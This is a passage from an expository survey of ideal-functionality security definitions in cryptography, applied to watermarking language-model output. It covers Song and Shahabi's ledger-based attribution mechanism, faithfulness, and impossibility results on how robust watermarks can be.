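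How damaging this is depends on whether we accept their definition of "ideal". The theorem does not cover a functionality whose security rests on a computational assumption. In the extreme case, the trusted party could run a real commitment scheme, and that scheme would then trivially realise the functionality. But anyone who used this functionality in a larger proof would have to deal with the scheme's assumptions again, which is the work a functionality is mainly meant to avoid. Datta and colleagues mention relaxing the definition as one option, but suspect that it may be more productive to prove conditional guarantees, which hold only in environments that meet stated requirements.

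### Faults in the signature specification

The commitment functionality matched its designers' intent but was hard to realise. For signatures, the specification itself was wrong several times. Canetti's lectures present four faulty attempts, some too strong and others too weak.

The first attempt had no keys or signatures. In the second, the functionality issues random strings as keys and signatures, and accepts only the exact entries in its log. This is too strict, because real keys and signatures need not be random, and a dishonest signer can produce valid signatures that are not in the log.

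The third attempt lets the attacker choose the strings and decide whether a dishonest signer's signatures are valid, but it does not record the verdicts. Suppose Mallory signs a contract and Bob has the signature verified. The attacker proposes to accept, and the functionality accepts. Later Bob takes the contract to court, where a judge submits the same message, signature and key. This time the attacker proposes to reject, and the functionality rejects. Mallory has disowned her signature, which a scheme with a deterministic verification algorithm would not allow. The fourth attempt prevents this by recording every verdict and repeating it whenever the same message, signature and key are submitted.

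Canetti then asks what happens if the verifier has the wrong key. In the fourth attempt, if the signer is honest, the functionality rejects any message that has no valid signature logged under the submitted key. Suppose the environment makes its own key pair, signs "pay 10 euros" with it, and asks Bob to verify the signature under that key. A real verification algorithm accepts the signature because it is valid for that key, but the functionality rejects it because its log contains nothing under that key. The environment can therefore always tell the real and ideal worlds apart, so no working signature scheme realises this version. The final version on Canetti's slides still has this rule. The corrected version from his 2003 paper (rules in the table above) avoids the problem by applying the rule only to the signer's own key.

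Published signature functionalities also had faults. Canetti's 2003 paper corrected the 2001 version and later ones. Backes and Hofheinz devoted a paper to such faults, *How to Break and Repair a Universally Composable Signature Functionality* (2004). In *Sound and Fine-grain Specification of Ideal Functionalities*, Garay, Kiayias and Zhou cite signatures as their example of a specification that had to be revised repeatedly.

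If a functionality requires too much, people will notice, because nobody can complete a proof that a scheme realises it. Requiring too little is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds, and may even be easier, but the scheme can lack a guarantee that users expect.

This problem has persisted despite experience. Arapinis, Cortier and colleagues (2025), in *Are ideal functionalities really ideal?*, found attacks on four functionalities, for electronic voting, joint computation on private data, anonymous lotteries and smart electricity meters. In each case the trusted party itself failed to provide a property that readers would expect of it. They propose treating the functionality as if it were a protocol and proving game-based properties about it. Any protocol that realises the functionality then has those properties too, because otherwise an environment could play the game and distinguish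 the protocol from the functionality by whether the attacker won. They repaired the four functionalities and checked their proofs with Squirrel, a program for verifying arguments about protocols.

Garay and colleagues instead build the functionality from the games. They turn each game into a small functionality that captures one property, then use an algebraic operation to combine these into a single functionality that guarantees every property. Every functionality in their scheme has the same two adjustable parts. One determines how much of each input the attacker learns, and the other checks whether each output is consistent with everything that has happened so far. The method produced a commitment functionality equivalent to the existing one. Its signature functionality differed from some earlier definitions and exposed their shortcomings.

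Both remedies depend on the separate properties that a functionality was supposed to replace. A trusted party's program can specify how those properties combine, but its designer still needs an independent account of what users expect in order to check the program.

### Faults in the framework

The composition theorem is the main reason to accept such a strict test, and it too has needed correction. Hofheinz and Shoup (2011), in *GNUC*, showed that the theorem was false as stated in the 2005 version of Canetti's framework. Their counterexample starts with a protocol that takes a bit from the attacker and passes it to the environment. A second protocol flips the bit before passing it on. The second protocol realises the first because the simulator can flip the attacker's bit in advance.

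A larger protocol can receive a bit c from the environment and run the plain protocol if c is 0 and the flipping protocol if c is 1. According to the composition theorem, we can replace the plain protocol with the flipping one. The larger protocol then flips the attacker's bit whatever c is. To reproduce this behaviour in the original system, the simulator must flip the bit when c is 0 and leave it alone when c is 1. But the simulator has no access to c, and in the 2005 version it can't detect which program a party is running. If the environment chooses c at random, the simulator is right only half the time.

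Hofheinz and Shoup built a framework, GNUC, in which a machine's name determines its program and its place in the hierarchy of calls, so the attacker can tell which protocol it is dealing with. GNUC also lets an attacker take over a subroutine only if it has taken over every program above it. The 2005 version lets an attacker take over just the subroutine that handles a party's messages and then send messages in that party's name, while the party still officially counts as honest. Hofheinz and Shoup stress that none of their objections reveals a gap in the security proof of an existing protocol.

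GNUC's hierarchy is restrictive because each subroutine may normally have only one caller. Camenisch and colleagues wanted more freedom, and complained that the existing frameworks often led to "underspecified protocols and formally incorrect proofs". Their framework, iUC, builds on an older and very general model called IITM and adds a single template for writing down any protocol. It can directly describe sessions that share a signature key, and parties that each choose their own name for a session. The conventions of Canetti's framework and GNUC assume that everyone in a session uses the same name for it. *Embedding the UC Model into the IITM Model*, by Rausch, Küsters and Chevalier, later connected Canetti's framework to IITM.

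Chevalier and Sageloli make the most sweeping criticism in *Diving Deep Into UC* (2025, published in a journal in 2026). They find flaws in "nearly all the fundamental concepts of UC" and report counterexamples, weaknesses in the proof of the composition theorem, and limitations that make the framework unusable for important classes of protocols. To repair the framework, they reformulate its main definitions while staying as close as possible to the original structure and intent.

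The protocol in the bit-flipping example is contrived, and a designer who only wants to state what a trusted party should do can ignore it. But such findings matter to a designer who relies on the composition theorem, because a proof depends on the definitions it uses. Canetti's framework has versions dated 2000, 2001, 2005, 2013 and 2018, so a claim that a scheme is "universally composable" is incomplete without the framework and version.

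## What would an ideal functionality for a watermark say?

The signature functionality settles disputes by consulting its log, and a trusted party for a watermark could do the same. Written as a program, it would have two instructions:

- When a user submits a prompt, draw a response from the original model, record the prompt and response, and return the response.
- When anyone submits a text, answer 1 if the text counts as the model's according to the record, and 0 otherwise.

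Deciding which text "counts as the model's" is hard because people copy single paragraphs and change words, and they can make a model repeat text that somebody else wrote. Song and Shahabi propose the ideal attribution mechanism as a precise way to decide such cases. It consists of a log, a rule for which passages in the log count, and a rule for how far an edited copy may differ from the original.

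### The ledger

The log is the ledger, a complete record of a model's prompts and responses in order. The provider can add entries but never change or remove them. If x₁ is the first prompt and u₁ the response to it, the ledger is the sequence

Π = ((x₁, u₁), (x₂, u₂), …).

For simplicity, tokens are again single bits, and all responses have the same length.

Time in the ledger advances with each token. Time (i, j) is the moment when the model has written j tokens of its i-th response. At time (3, 0), for example, the third prompt has arrived but the model has not begun to answer. The ledger at time t, written Π_t, contains all earlier exchanges in full and the current one up to that point.

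For each time t, the mechanism has a function R_t that takes any string ζ and returns 1 if ζ is attributable to the provider and 0 if not. The function is deterministic, so two people with the same ledger and rules always reach the same verdict.

### Which passages count

An attribution map M makes the decision for a single exchange. It takes a prompt x and a response u, and returns the set of passages in u that count as the model's, where a passage is any run of consecutive tokens. Song and Shahabi require three axioms:

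1. **Empty start.** Before the model has written anything, the set is empty.
2. **Monotonicity.** As the response grows, passages can enter the set but never leave it.
3. **New attributions end in the latest token.** When the model writes a token, the only passages that can enter the set are those that end with it.

Suppose the model writes "the old lighthouse keeper" one word at a time. The map must either add "old lighthouse" to the set as soon as "lighthouse" appears or leave it out. When "keeper" appears, only four passages can enter the set: "keeper", "lighthouse keeper", "old lighthouse keeper" and the whole phrase. "Old lighthouse" can enter later only if the model writes it again.

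The map judges each passage as soon as it is complete because a response can stop after any token. If the model writes a famous sentence and then adds "as Dickens put it", the map therefore can't use the added words to withdraw an earlier attribution. It can still use the prompt, the preceding text and the model's probabilities, which will often show that the model was reciting.

The attributable set for the whole ledger is the union of the sets for its exchanges. No passage spans two responses, so an essay assembled from two responses does not count as a single passage, although each copied piece may count as one.

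A map is awkward to define directly because it assigns a set to every possible response. A selection rule Z is easier to write. It takes the prompt x, the part ρ of the response before a passage, and the passage ζ itself, and returns 1 or 0. A rule defines a map whose set starts empty and, after each token, gains every passage ending there for which Z returns 1. Conversely, a map defines a rule in which Z(x, ρ, ζ) is 1 exactly when the last token of ζ causes ζ to enter the set.

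Song and Shahabi prove that every selection rule produces a map that satisfies the axioms, and that every such map comes from a selection rule. The second half of the proof depends on the third axiom. Only passages ending in the latest token can enter, so a rule that examines those passages misses nothing. Different rules can produce the same map, however. If a response contains the same sentence twice, selecting both occurrences has the same effect as selecting only the first.

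Cohen and colleagues had already tried to standardise such decisions by dividing each response into consecutive blocks. Their detector must flag any text that approximates at least k of the blocks, where k depends on the scheme. Selection rules also allow overlapping passages. More importantly, the ledger gives one verdict for each text, whereas the block conditions apply to each exchange separately.

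### Planting a text in the ledger

The simplest selection rule selects everything the model writes. But a user can type "copy this text" followed by a page of *The Hobbit*. The model will almost certainly return the page, and under this rule Tolkien's words will be attributed to the provider. A malicious classmate could do the same with an essay that a student wrote without any help. Even the ideal mechanism would then attribute the student's essay to the provider, so improving the detector could not fix the error.

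Song and Shahabi rule this out with a condition called attribution soundness. Fix a string y before the ledger begins. An attacker B knows y and tries to make it attributable by sending prompts to the original model. The mechanism is sound if, for every y and every B that sends at most polynomially many prompts,

Pr[y ∈ M(Π)] is negligible,

where Π is the ledger of B's conversation with the model. B can have unlimited computing power.

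The soundness of a detector, as defined earlier, concerns text written independently of the watermark keys. Attribution soundness depends only on the model's random choices and the selection rule, not on any keys or detector, so a designer can check it before choosing a scheme.

If the condition holds, common phrases practically never count as the model's, because anyone could have listed them in advance. The condition also separates two providers that run identical models. The second provider generates its responses independently, so relative to the first provider they can be treated as fixed in advance. The two attributable sets therefore share no string, except with negligible probability. This exclusivity strengthens the claim of ownership that Song and Shahabi take attribution to be.

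One way to achieve soundness is to select a passage only if it was improbable when the model wrote it. Given the prompt and the preceding text, the model must have had a probability of at most 2^(−α) of continuing with that passage. The proof is short. At each position in the ledger where y could end, either the rule rejects y or the model had at most a 2^(−α) chance of writing it there. If the ledger contains T tokens, the total probability that y becomes attributable is therefore at most

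T · 2^(−α).

With α = 100 and a trillion tokens, this is less than one in a quintillion. The copied page of *The Hobbit* fails the test because its probability is close to 1 after the instruction to copy it. A passage of 200 fair coin flips has probability 2^(−200) and passes easily. If the model is 99 per cent sure of each of the 200 bits, the likeliest passage has a probability of about 13 per cent, so it fails too.

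Song and Shahabi also prove a partial converse. Suppose that some prompt leads the model, with more than negligible probability, to write a particular opening followed by a passage that the rule selects there. The mechanism is then unsound, because an attacker can submit that prompt.

The converse does not cover an attacker who asks for 200 random bits followed by a copy of y, because each complete response has a probability of at most 2^(−200). But a rule that selected y after every such opening would let the attacker plant y every time. The 2^(−α) test prevents this because it uses the probability of y given the random bits, which is close to 1.

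Soundness alone does not make a mechanism useful, since a rule that selects nothing is perfectly sound.

### Allowing for edits

So far only exact copies count. To include edited ones, the designer chooses a closeness predicate Φ. Song and Shahabi mainly use the equal-length rule from earlier, known as the Hamming predicate, and write r for the number of differing positions it allows. The expansion of a string is the set of all strings close to it, and the expansion of a set combines the expansions of its members. The verdict becomes

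R_t(ζ) = 1 exactly when ζ ∈ Φ(M(Π_t)).

Song and Shahabi keep Φ separate from the map, although it could be merged in, so that the designer decides separately which of the model's passages count and which edits to tolerate.

For example, suppose a block is 8 bits long and r is 1. The selection rule divides each response into consecutive blocks and selects all of them. If the model has written only one response, 10110010 01100111, the ledger contains two blocks.

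| Candidate | Comparison with the ledger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10110010 | Identical to the first block | Accept |
| 10110011 | Differs from the first block in the last bit | Accept |
| 10110001 | Differs from the first block in two bits, and from the second in more | Reject |
| 01001101 | Differs from the first block in all eight bits, and from the second in three | Reject |
| 00100110 | Exact copy of bits 5 to 12, but at least two bits from either block | Reject |

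The last candidate occurs word for word in the response, but it straddles the boundary between the blocks. A designer who thinks it should count can change the rule to select every run of 8 bits. For candidates longer than a block, Song and Shahabi slide a block-length window along the text and check each position, so adding text in front of a whole pasted block can't hide it.

Eight-bit blocks are far too short for soundness. Each block is close to 9 of the 256 possible strings, namely itself and the 8 that differ from it in one bit. If the model writes random bits, a string fixed in advance has a 3.5 per cent chance of being close to any given block, and a slightly better than even chance of being close to at least one of 20. With 128-bit blocks and the same one-bit tolerance, the chance for each block falls to about 4 in 10^37.

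Tolerating edits can also make planting possible again, even with long passages. Suppose an attacker gives the model a 1,000-bit text and asks for a copy with 50 bits flipped at random. There are about 2^282 possible responses, so if the model follows the instruction exactly, each is improbable enough to pass the 2^(−α) test with α = 100. The original differs from each response in only 50 places, so if r is 50, the original is attributable even though the attacker chose it in advance.

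Song and Shahabi's first definition of attribution soundness does not exclude this attack, because it applies to the set before expansion. They show that a faithful watermark needs a stronger version, which applies to the expanded set. A rule can prevent the attack by requiring that the model was uncertain throughout most of a passage, rather than only that the passage as a whole was improbable.

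Proofreading raises a similar problem without an attacker. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reports that the watermark on Anthropic's Claude models flags text that the model only proofread, which the Act exempts. If the model moves only two commas in an email, its response is very close to the user's draft. A rule that selects every long passage would attribute both versions to the provider, while one that requires uncertainty throughout would attribute neither, unless the model had rewritten much of the email.

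Whether the ideal functionality should flag an email that a model only proofread depends on what the verdict is for. A provider using the watermark to claim ownership should not claim the email, but someone who wants to know whether AI touched it at all might want it flagged. To write an explicit selection rule, the designer has to choose between these purposes. The ideal rule can use the prompt, but a detector usually can't, so a real scheme can treat proofreading differently from writing only if the difference leaves some trace in the text.

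The choice of predicate is just as open to dispute. Lin and colleagues doubt that any single predicate can capture every judgement people make about attribution, since a text can be close to a response without deserving to be attributed to the provider. They propose that the detector also return the passage the text seems to derive from, so that a teacher, for example, can compare the two.

### Why a key has to replace the ledger

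A provider that kept the ledger could run the ideal mechanism directly and would not need a watermark. Song and Shahabi give three reasons against this:

- **Privacy.** A leak of users' conversations could make the provider liable, and storing the data at all brings obligations under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.
- **Promises to customers.** Some services, including ChatGPT Enterprise, offer "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store prompts or responses.
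- **Cost of public checking.** If anyone is to be able to check a text, the provider has to share the ledger and update it continuously, and each check has to search all of it. This would be a burden even if nobody minded the loss of privacy.

Logging alone would not satisfy the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026 as a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's marking rules. According to the law firm Freshfields, the code requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens and makes internal logging an optional supplement. Another law firm, PLMJ, notes that the code describes logging as better suited to text than to images or sound, but insufficient on its own.

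A watermarking scheme replaces the ledger with short keys that never need updating. The provider draws the keys before receiving any prompts, so they can't reveal anything about users. Wat makes each response depend on the keys, so the text itself contains the evidence that the ledger would have supplied.

The ideal mechanism's output on a text can change from 0 to 1 as the ledger grows, but a detector with a fixed key has no access to new entries. This difference rules out some attribution maps.

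### Faithfulness

Song and Shahabi use two conditions, one for each instruction in the trusted party's program, to define when a scheme without a ledger behaves as if it had one.

The first is undetectability, in the sense defined earlier. In symbols, for every efficient observer A, the difference

| Pr[A outputs 1 with the original model] − Pr[A outputs 1 with Wat] |

must be negligible. Here A can also compute the original model's probabilities, since the definition assumes an efficiently computable model. The restriction to efficient observers is unavoidable. The survey *SoK* (2024) notes that no watermark can be undetectable to an observer with unlimited computing power.

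Undetectability guarantees the quality of the text and also that the watermarked model's ledger looks like the original's. Suppose an efficient attacker could plant a fixed string in the watermarked model's ledger but not in the original's. An observer could then tell the two models apart by running the attacker and checking whether the string had become attributable. Attribution soundness, which the designer proves for the original model, therefore also protects users of the watermarked model from efficient attackers.

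The second condition, faithfulness, requires the detector to agree with the ideal attribution mechanism except with negligible probability. Formally, every efficient attacker A that can send prompts to Wat and texts to Ver must satisfy

Pr[A outputs a string ζ with Ver(ζ) ≠ R_s(ζ)] is negligible.

Here s is the time when A outputs ζ, and R_s includes the tolerance for edits. A is a black-box adversary, which can query the detector but does not hold the verification key. Song and Shahabi see A as a model of honest users, who run the detector only to check texts.

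In this definition A sends all the prompts, so it sees the whole ledger and can work out R_s. It can therefore check the detector's answer on any text and search for one where the detector is wrong. Faithfulness requires that this search almost always fails.

The detector can be wrong in two ways. In the 8-bit example, rejecting 10110011 would be a false negative, because the string is close to a block in the ledger. Accepting 01001101 would be a false positive. Preventing false negatives is robustness, and preventing false positives is soundness. The familiar variants of both differ only in what the attacker has to work with:

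| Guarantee | Error the attacker tries to cause | What the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive robustness | False negative | One response |
| Adaptive robustness | False negative | Many responses |
| Usual soundness | False positive | No responses or verdicts |
| Soundness under faithfulness | False positive | Many responses and verdicts |
| Unforgeability | False positive | Many responses and the verification key |

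The usual form of soundness follows from the axioms. If the attacker has received no responses, the ledger is empty, so the attributable set is empty too. Any acceptance would then be a false positive, so the detector must reject any text the attacker produces.

The wider form also covers a student who reads a model's draft and then writes a quite different essay. If the essay is not close to any attributable passage, a faithful detector accepts it with negligible probability.

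The selection rule also replaces the separate exemptions for predictable text in earlier definitions of robustness. In counting both false negatives and false positives, it excludes the same passages as too predictable.

All of this depends on the chosen map and predicate. For example, if the selection rule selects nothing, the unmodified model with a detector that always outputs 0 is both undetectable and perfectly faithful. In a summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Song and Shahabi write that a watermark should be judged by how closely its detector matches the ideal benchmark, but a reader has to judge the benchmark itself first.

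### Is this universal composability?

Song and Shahabi were inspired by cryptography's comparison of ideal and real worlds. Alrabiah and colleagues had already applied this comparison to pseudorandom codes, using an imaginary encoder that logs random strings and a decoder that searches the log for a close match.

Undetectability and faithfulness together yield such a comparison. For a user with access to Wat and Ver, faithfulness lets us replace Ver with the ideal verdicts, because the user will practically never submit a text on which they differ. Undetectability then lets us replace Wat with the original model, because an efficient user can compute the ideal verdicts from the ledger, so receiving them doesn't help the user tell Wat from the original model. The result is the two-instruction program at the start of this section, so no efficient user can tell the real scheme from the trusted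 party.

Faithfulness is still not a definition in the universal composability framework. It has no simulator, and no environment that runs other protocols alongside the watermark while working with an attacker. It also doesn't cover an attacker who holds the verification key, because the trusted party's program has no key to hand over. Cao (2026), in *Ideal Pseudorandom Code, Revisited*, observes that earlier security definitions for pseudorandom codes lack explicit parties, sessions and corruption, and faithfulness lacks them too. The composition theorem therefore does not apply, so a school that builds a disciplinary procedure around a faithful watermark can't use the theorem to show that the whole procedure is secure.

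## Which specifications can be ruled out before anyone builds a scheme?

The commitment functionality took only two lines to write, but no protocol between two parties alone can realise it. A watermark specification can also be impossible to meet, and a designer can often discover this from the ledger, the selection rule and the closeness predicate, without considering a particular scheme.

### A fixed key cannot follow a predictable ledger

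The ledger grows while the verification key stays the same. This is usually harmless, because a new response adds passages that nobody could have predicted, so nobody has already asked the detector about them. It becomes a problem when someone can name a string that is not yet attributable but soon will be.

Song and Shahabi show that this is easy for an observer who can query the detector in the middle of a response. Suppose the earlier mechanism uses 8-bit blocks and, at first, accepts only exact copies. The model is writing random bits and has produced 1011001, one bit short of a block. The observer submits 10110010. The ledger contains no complete block, so the ideal verdict is 0. Half the time, the model's next bit is 0, which completes the block and changes the ideal verdict on the same string to 1. The detector's key has not changed, so it gives the same answer both times, and one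 of those answers is wrong.

Song and Shahabi call an unfinished response of this kind an edge-of-inclusion string. When the model writes random bits, an observer who waits for such a string and guesses its completion succeeds with probability above ½(1 − c), where c is the chance that no such string appears before the conversation ends. Unless the rule selects almost nothing, the observer can make c arbitrarily small by sending more prompts, so the probability of success is about one half.

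Tolerating edits makes the guess easier. If one bit may differ, 10110010 becomes attributable whatever the eighth bit is. With 128-bit blocks and a tolerance of 12 bits, the observer can name a string when 20 bits are still missing, because a random guess at those bits has at most 12 errors about 87 per cent of the time.

A specification that rules out such predictions has a property that Song and Shahabi call anytime soundness. An attacker converses with the original model, names a string ζ at time s, and continues until time T. The mechanism is anytime sound if, for every such attacker,

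Pr[R_s(ζ) = 0 and R_T(ζ) = 1] is negligible.

Here R includes the tolerance for edits. If the attacker has to name ζ before the first prompt, this becomes attribution soundness for the expanded set.

Faithfulness is impossible without anytime soundness. To prove this, suppose that an efficient attacker can, with non-negligible probability ε, name a string whose ideal verdict later changes. As with planted strings, undetectability ensures that the attack works almost as well on the watermarked model.

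A second attacker runs the first one and tosses a coin. On heads it submits ζ to the detector immediately, and on tails it waits until time T. The ideal verdict is 0 at the earlier time and 1 at the later one, but the detector gives the same answer at both, so the attacker has an even chance of submitting ζ when that answer is wrong. It therefore exposes an error with probability of about ε/2, and the scheme is not faithful. For random bits, ε is about one half, so this happens about a quarter of the time. The argument does not depend on how Wat or Ver works, so a more sophisticated scheme would fail too.

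Song and Shahabi therefore change the specification so that users receive the model's output in whole blocks and can query the detector only between blocks. They prove that the block rule is then anytime sound for random bits, provided each block has at least λ bits and the tolerance is a fixed fraction below one half. The next block is independent of everything written so far, so it is very unlikely to be close to a string that somebody has already named. With 128-bit blocks and a tolerance of 12 bits, the chance is less than one in 10^22 per block.

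As a result, if an honest student's essay is not close to anything the model has written for the student so far, it will almost certainly stay unattributed as the ledger grows. However, the proof covers only random bits. For real text, the selection rule must also leave out predictable blocks, or an attacker could specify a text between blocks and ask the model to copy it.

### Detection cannot survive changes to half the bits

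The strict unforgeability of ordinary signatures would rule out any edits, but a closeness predicate can tolerate so many edits that soundness becomes impossible. Suppose the detector must recognise a response after an editor has changed half its bits. If the editor replaces every bit with a fair coin toss, about half the tosses will match the original bits, so the new text will differ from the response in about half its positions. But the new text is independent of both the response and the key, so robustness requires Ver to accept a string that soundness requires it to reject.

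*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (Francati, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to prove that no sound scheme for binary outputs can survive changes to slightly more than half the bits. The small margin allows for tosses that happen to change more than half. For a response of 10,000 bits, the paper's upper bound on the chance that the tosses change more than 55 per cent of the bits is about 6 in 100 million.

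The theorem makes no assumption about anyone's computing power. It holds even if the provider keeps the key secret and the detector knows the prompt. The editor does not need to see any earlier responses. The theorem therefore rules out the weakest, non-adaptive form of robustness and all stronger forms.

Allowing more false positives barely helps. A response that the editor has randomised is a random string, so the detector accepts it exactly as often as it accepts other random strings. If the detector accepts at most half of random strings, it misses at least half of the randomised responses.

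The theorem also can't be strengthened by lowering the threshold, because Francati and colleagues construct a code that meets both requirements right up to the limit. Its secret key is a random string, which is also the only codeword. The decoder recognises any string that differs from the key in slightly fewer than half its positions, and it almost never recognises unrelated strings, because they differ in about half. This code would be useless as a watermark, since every response would be identical. Alrabiah and colleagues come equally close to the limit with codewords that look random, even against an editor who holds the encoding key.

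The theorem limits what a designer can write into the predicate, but it does not describe a realistic threat to text, because replacing half the bits of an essay at random would produce gibberish. The same problem appears in the ledger. A string fixed in advance has at least an even chance of differing from a random block in no more than half its positions, so one response from the model would often make somebody else's string attributable.

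### A mark that carries a message tolerates half as much

A provider might want the mark to carry information, such as which version of the model wrote the text. Alrabiah and colleagues show that a mark carrying even a single bit cannot survive changes to a quarter of the positions.

An attacker obtains one codeword that encodes 0 and another that encodes 1. Both look random, so they agree in about half their positions. The attacker keeps the bits on which they agree and settles the disagreements by taking half from each:

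| String | Bits | Distance from the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Codeword for 0 | 10110010 | 2 of 8 |
| Codeword for 1 | 10011100 | 2 of 8 |
| Mixture | 10110100 | – |

The mixture differs from each codeword in a quarter of its positions. A decoder that tolerates this many changes has to return both 0, because the mixture is close to the first codeword, and 1, because it is close to the second. The ideal functionality is already ambiguous, because it searches the log for a close match and returns that match's message, but here two matches have different messages. Detection alone avoids the problem, since both matches lead to the answer "marked".

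Alrabiah and colleagues built codes that carry one bit and survive changes to any fraction below a quarter, so this limit is also exact. For detection alone, their code covers the range between a quarter and a half when the attacker cannot query the decoder. They left open whether a code could match the ideal functionality in that range when the attacker can query the decoder, and thought this would need new ideas.

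### The limit depends on the model's uncertainty

With a larger alphabet, a random replacement is less likely to match the original symbol. For q symbols it differs with probability 1 − 1/q, and Francati and colleagues prove that this is the exact limit in general. The limit is one half for bits, three quarters for four symbols, and 99.999 per cent for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which would hardly restrict the designer.

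That figure is misleading for real text, because a model seldom chooses evenly among all its tokens. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for a sequence in which each token is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. Each choice has only one bit of entropy. By changing at most half the tokens, an editor can reach at least half of all possible sequences. If the detector accepts all of these, it accepts a random sequence at least half the time and is not sound. Otherwise, the editor can reach a sequence that the detector rejects. The limit is therefore one half again, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

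The same reasoning applies to more predictable text. Suppose a model generates independent bits, each with a 99 per cent chance of taking its more likely value. Two responses to the same prompt then differ in only about 2 per cent of their positions. If one is marked and the other comes from the original model, soundness requires the detector to reject the second. Therefore, no undetectable and sound scheme can tolerate changes to much more than 2 per cent of such text. The designer has to set a smaller tolerance for predictable passages or use a selection rule that leaves them out.

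Mazor and colleagues made progress on the separate question of how much uncertainty a scheme needs in practice. They compare their schemes with two from 2024, one by Christ and Gunn and one by Golowich and Moitra. Each scheme needs a long stretch of text in which a constant fraction of the tokens have the entropy shown.

| Scheme | Entropy needed per token | Share of edits tolerated | Main assumption |
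|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and Gunn | Grows with the logarithm of the vocabulary size | Just under half, for random substitutions | Learning parity with noise is hard |
| Golowich and Moitra | Grows with the security parameter | Nearly all, chosen by the attacker | A special kind of pseudorandom function exists |
| Mazor and colleagues, first scheme | One bit | Just under half, for random substitutions | Learning parity with noise is hard |
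| Mazor and colleagues, scheme for chosen edits | One bit, across the whole response | A very small constant share, chosen by the attacker | A newer conjecture about "permuted codes" |

Learning parity with noise is the problem of recovering a secret from many random linear equations in its bits when some of the answers are wrong. The schemes that use it assume the problem stays hard even for attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time.

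The new schemes embed a codeword from a pseudorandom code. To mark a token, the program draws two candidates from the model and uses a secret function to assign each a bit. If the bits differ, it outputs the candidate whose bit matches the next bit of the codeword. If they are the same, it outputs one at random. Both candidates come from the model and the codeword looks random, so the text looks unchanged.

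If no token has more than a 50 per cent chance of coming next, the two candidates differ at least half the time, and when they differ, their assigned bits also differ half the time. The program can therefore choose the right bit in at least a quarter of cases, and in the rest it is right by luck half the time, so it embeds at least five eighths of these bits correctly. If 40 per cent of the tokens are this uncertain and the rest are completely predictable, about 45 per cent of the codeword is wrong before anyone edits the text. The limit of one half therefore matters for ordinary prose, because embedding the mark can use up most of the errors the code can tolerate.

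Deletions are harder to handle because they shift the text out of alignment with the codeword. Mazor and colleagues can handle both random deletions and random substitutions, but only if the combined errors from embedding and editing behave like independent random bit flips, or if someone constructs a stronger binary code than any now known. They concede that the first condition is unrealistic for most natural language, where uncertainty varies from word to word and is correlated between neighbouring words.

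### Can the predicate accept any text of equal quality?

All these limits concern predicates that count changes. But a student hiding the origin of an essay does not care how many words change, as long as the essay would get the same grade. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a strong watermark as one that no efficient attacker can remove without a significant loss of quality. The paper measures quality with a function that maps a prompt and a response to a score between 0 and 1.

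Their theorem has three main assumptions:

1. The attacker can score any response, at least up to the quality of the model's own.
2. The attacker can make random changes that have some fixed chance of leaving the quality no lower.
3. Such changes can lead from any sufficiently good response to any other, and after a manageable number of them the result practically no longer depends on the starting text.

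Under these assumptions, strong watermarking is impossible. If a scheme has false-positive rate ε, an efficient attacker can obtain an unmarked response at least as good as the marked one with probability about (1 − ε)/2, which is 45 per cent if the detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of unrelated texts. The probability approaches 1 − ε if the third assumption also covers responses of lower quality. Keeping the detection key secret does not prevent this, and the attacker needs neither a comparable model nor knowledge of how the scheme works.

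Suppose a designer chooses a predicate that counts a text as close to a response whenever the text answers the same prompt at least as well. Robustness for this predicate is exactly strong watermarking, so no scheme with a low false-positive rate can achieve it if the assumptions hold.

This predicate has another problem, which exists even if the second and third assumptions are false. Suppose a student writes a good essay on the causes of the First World War without help. The next day a classmate puts the same question to the model and receives an essay of similar quality. The student's essay now counts as close to an entry in the ledger, so the ideal mechanism attributes it to the provider. Anyone who has a good text can get it attributed to the provider by asking the model the question it answers. The mechanism is therefore not anytime sound, and no watermark can be faithful to it. The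 theorem of Zhang and colleagues shows that even someone who could not have written a good essay can obtain an unmarked one.

The theorem does not cover narrower robustness guarantees. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark weak if it resists only a specified set of changes, such as those within a certain distance of the original, and they do not study such schemes. The Hamming predicate specifies this kind of robustness, so the theorem does not rule it out. Zhang and colleagues consider weak watermarks useful for keeping model output out of training data and for making cheating less convenient, but not for stopping a determined attacker.

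### How plausible are the assumptions?

Zhang and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that checking work is no harder than producing it. A model good enough to write an essay should be able to grade it, and they expect grading to become easier as models improve.

They defend the other two by arguing that watermarking itself needs many good responses. If a prompt asks for the solution of a set of equations in a fixed format, there is only one good answer, so the attacker can't vary it and the provider can't mark it. Where a mark is possible, the key must pick out a small part of a large set of good responses, and they think the attacker should usually be able to move from one response in that set to another. The attacker also has an easier task than the provider, because the provider's scheme must preserve quality reliably, while the attacker's changes only have to preserve it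 some of the time.

This shows that a large set of good responses must exist, but not that small changes connect them. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) give the example of two good answers to a request for a story, *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings*. Turning one into the other by small steps would probably produce some incoherent mixtures. Good responses might therefore form islands, with no path between them that keeps quality high. The researchers accept that larger edits or brief drops in quality might make it possible to move from one island to another.

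They also tested the assumptions experimentally. To see whether edited texts can still be traced to their originals, they generated two responses to the same prompt, edited one up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which response the edited text came from. If the third assumption held within that number of edits, the model could only guess. One model identified the original in 98.8 per cent of 4,555 tests, and stronger models resolved the remaining cases.

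In a second experiment, people compared 795 edited texts with their originals, and automated judges tried to predict their verdicts. The best judge's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 77.4 per cent. Errors at this rate build up over many edits. In the final experiment, attacks on three watermarks succeeded 26 per cent of the time on average, but only about 10 per cent once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had dropped.

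The evidence for the third assumption is strong for the kinds of edits tested. But losing all connection to the original is sufficient, not necessary, for losing the mark. In the experiments, marks disappeared in about a quarter of cases, even though edits of the same kinds left every text traceable. The low average success rate combines effective and ineffective attacks, and a real attacker would not choose among them at random. The best combination of attack and watermark succeeded about 49 per cent of the time after human review.

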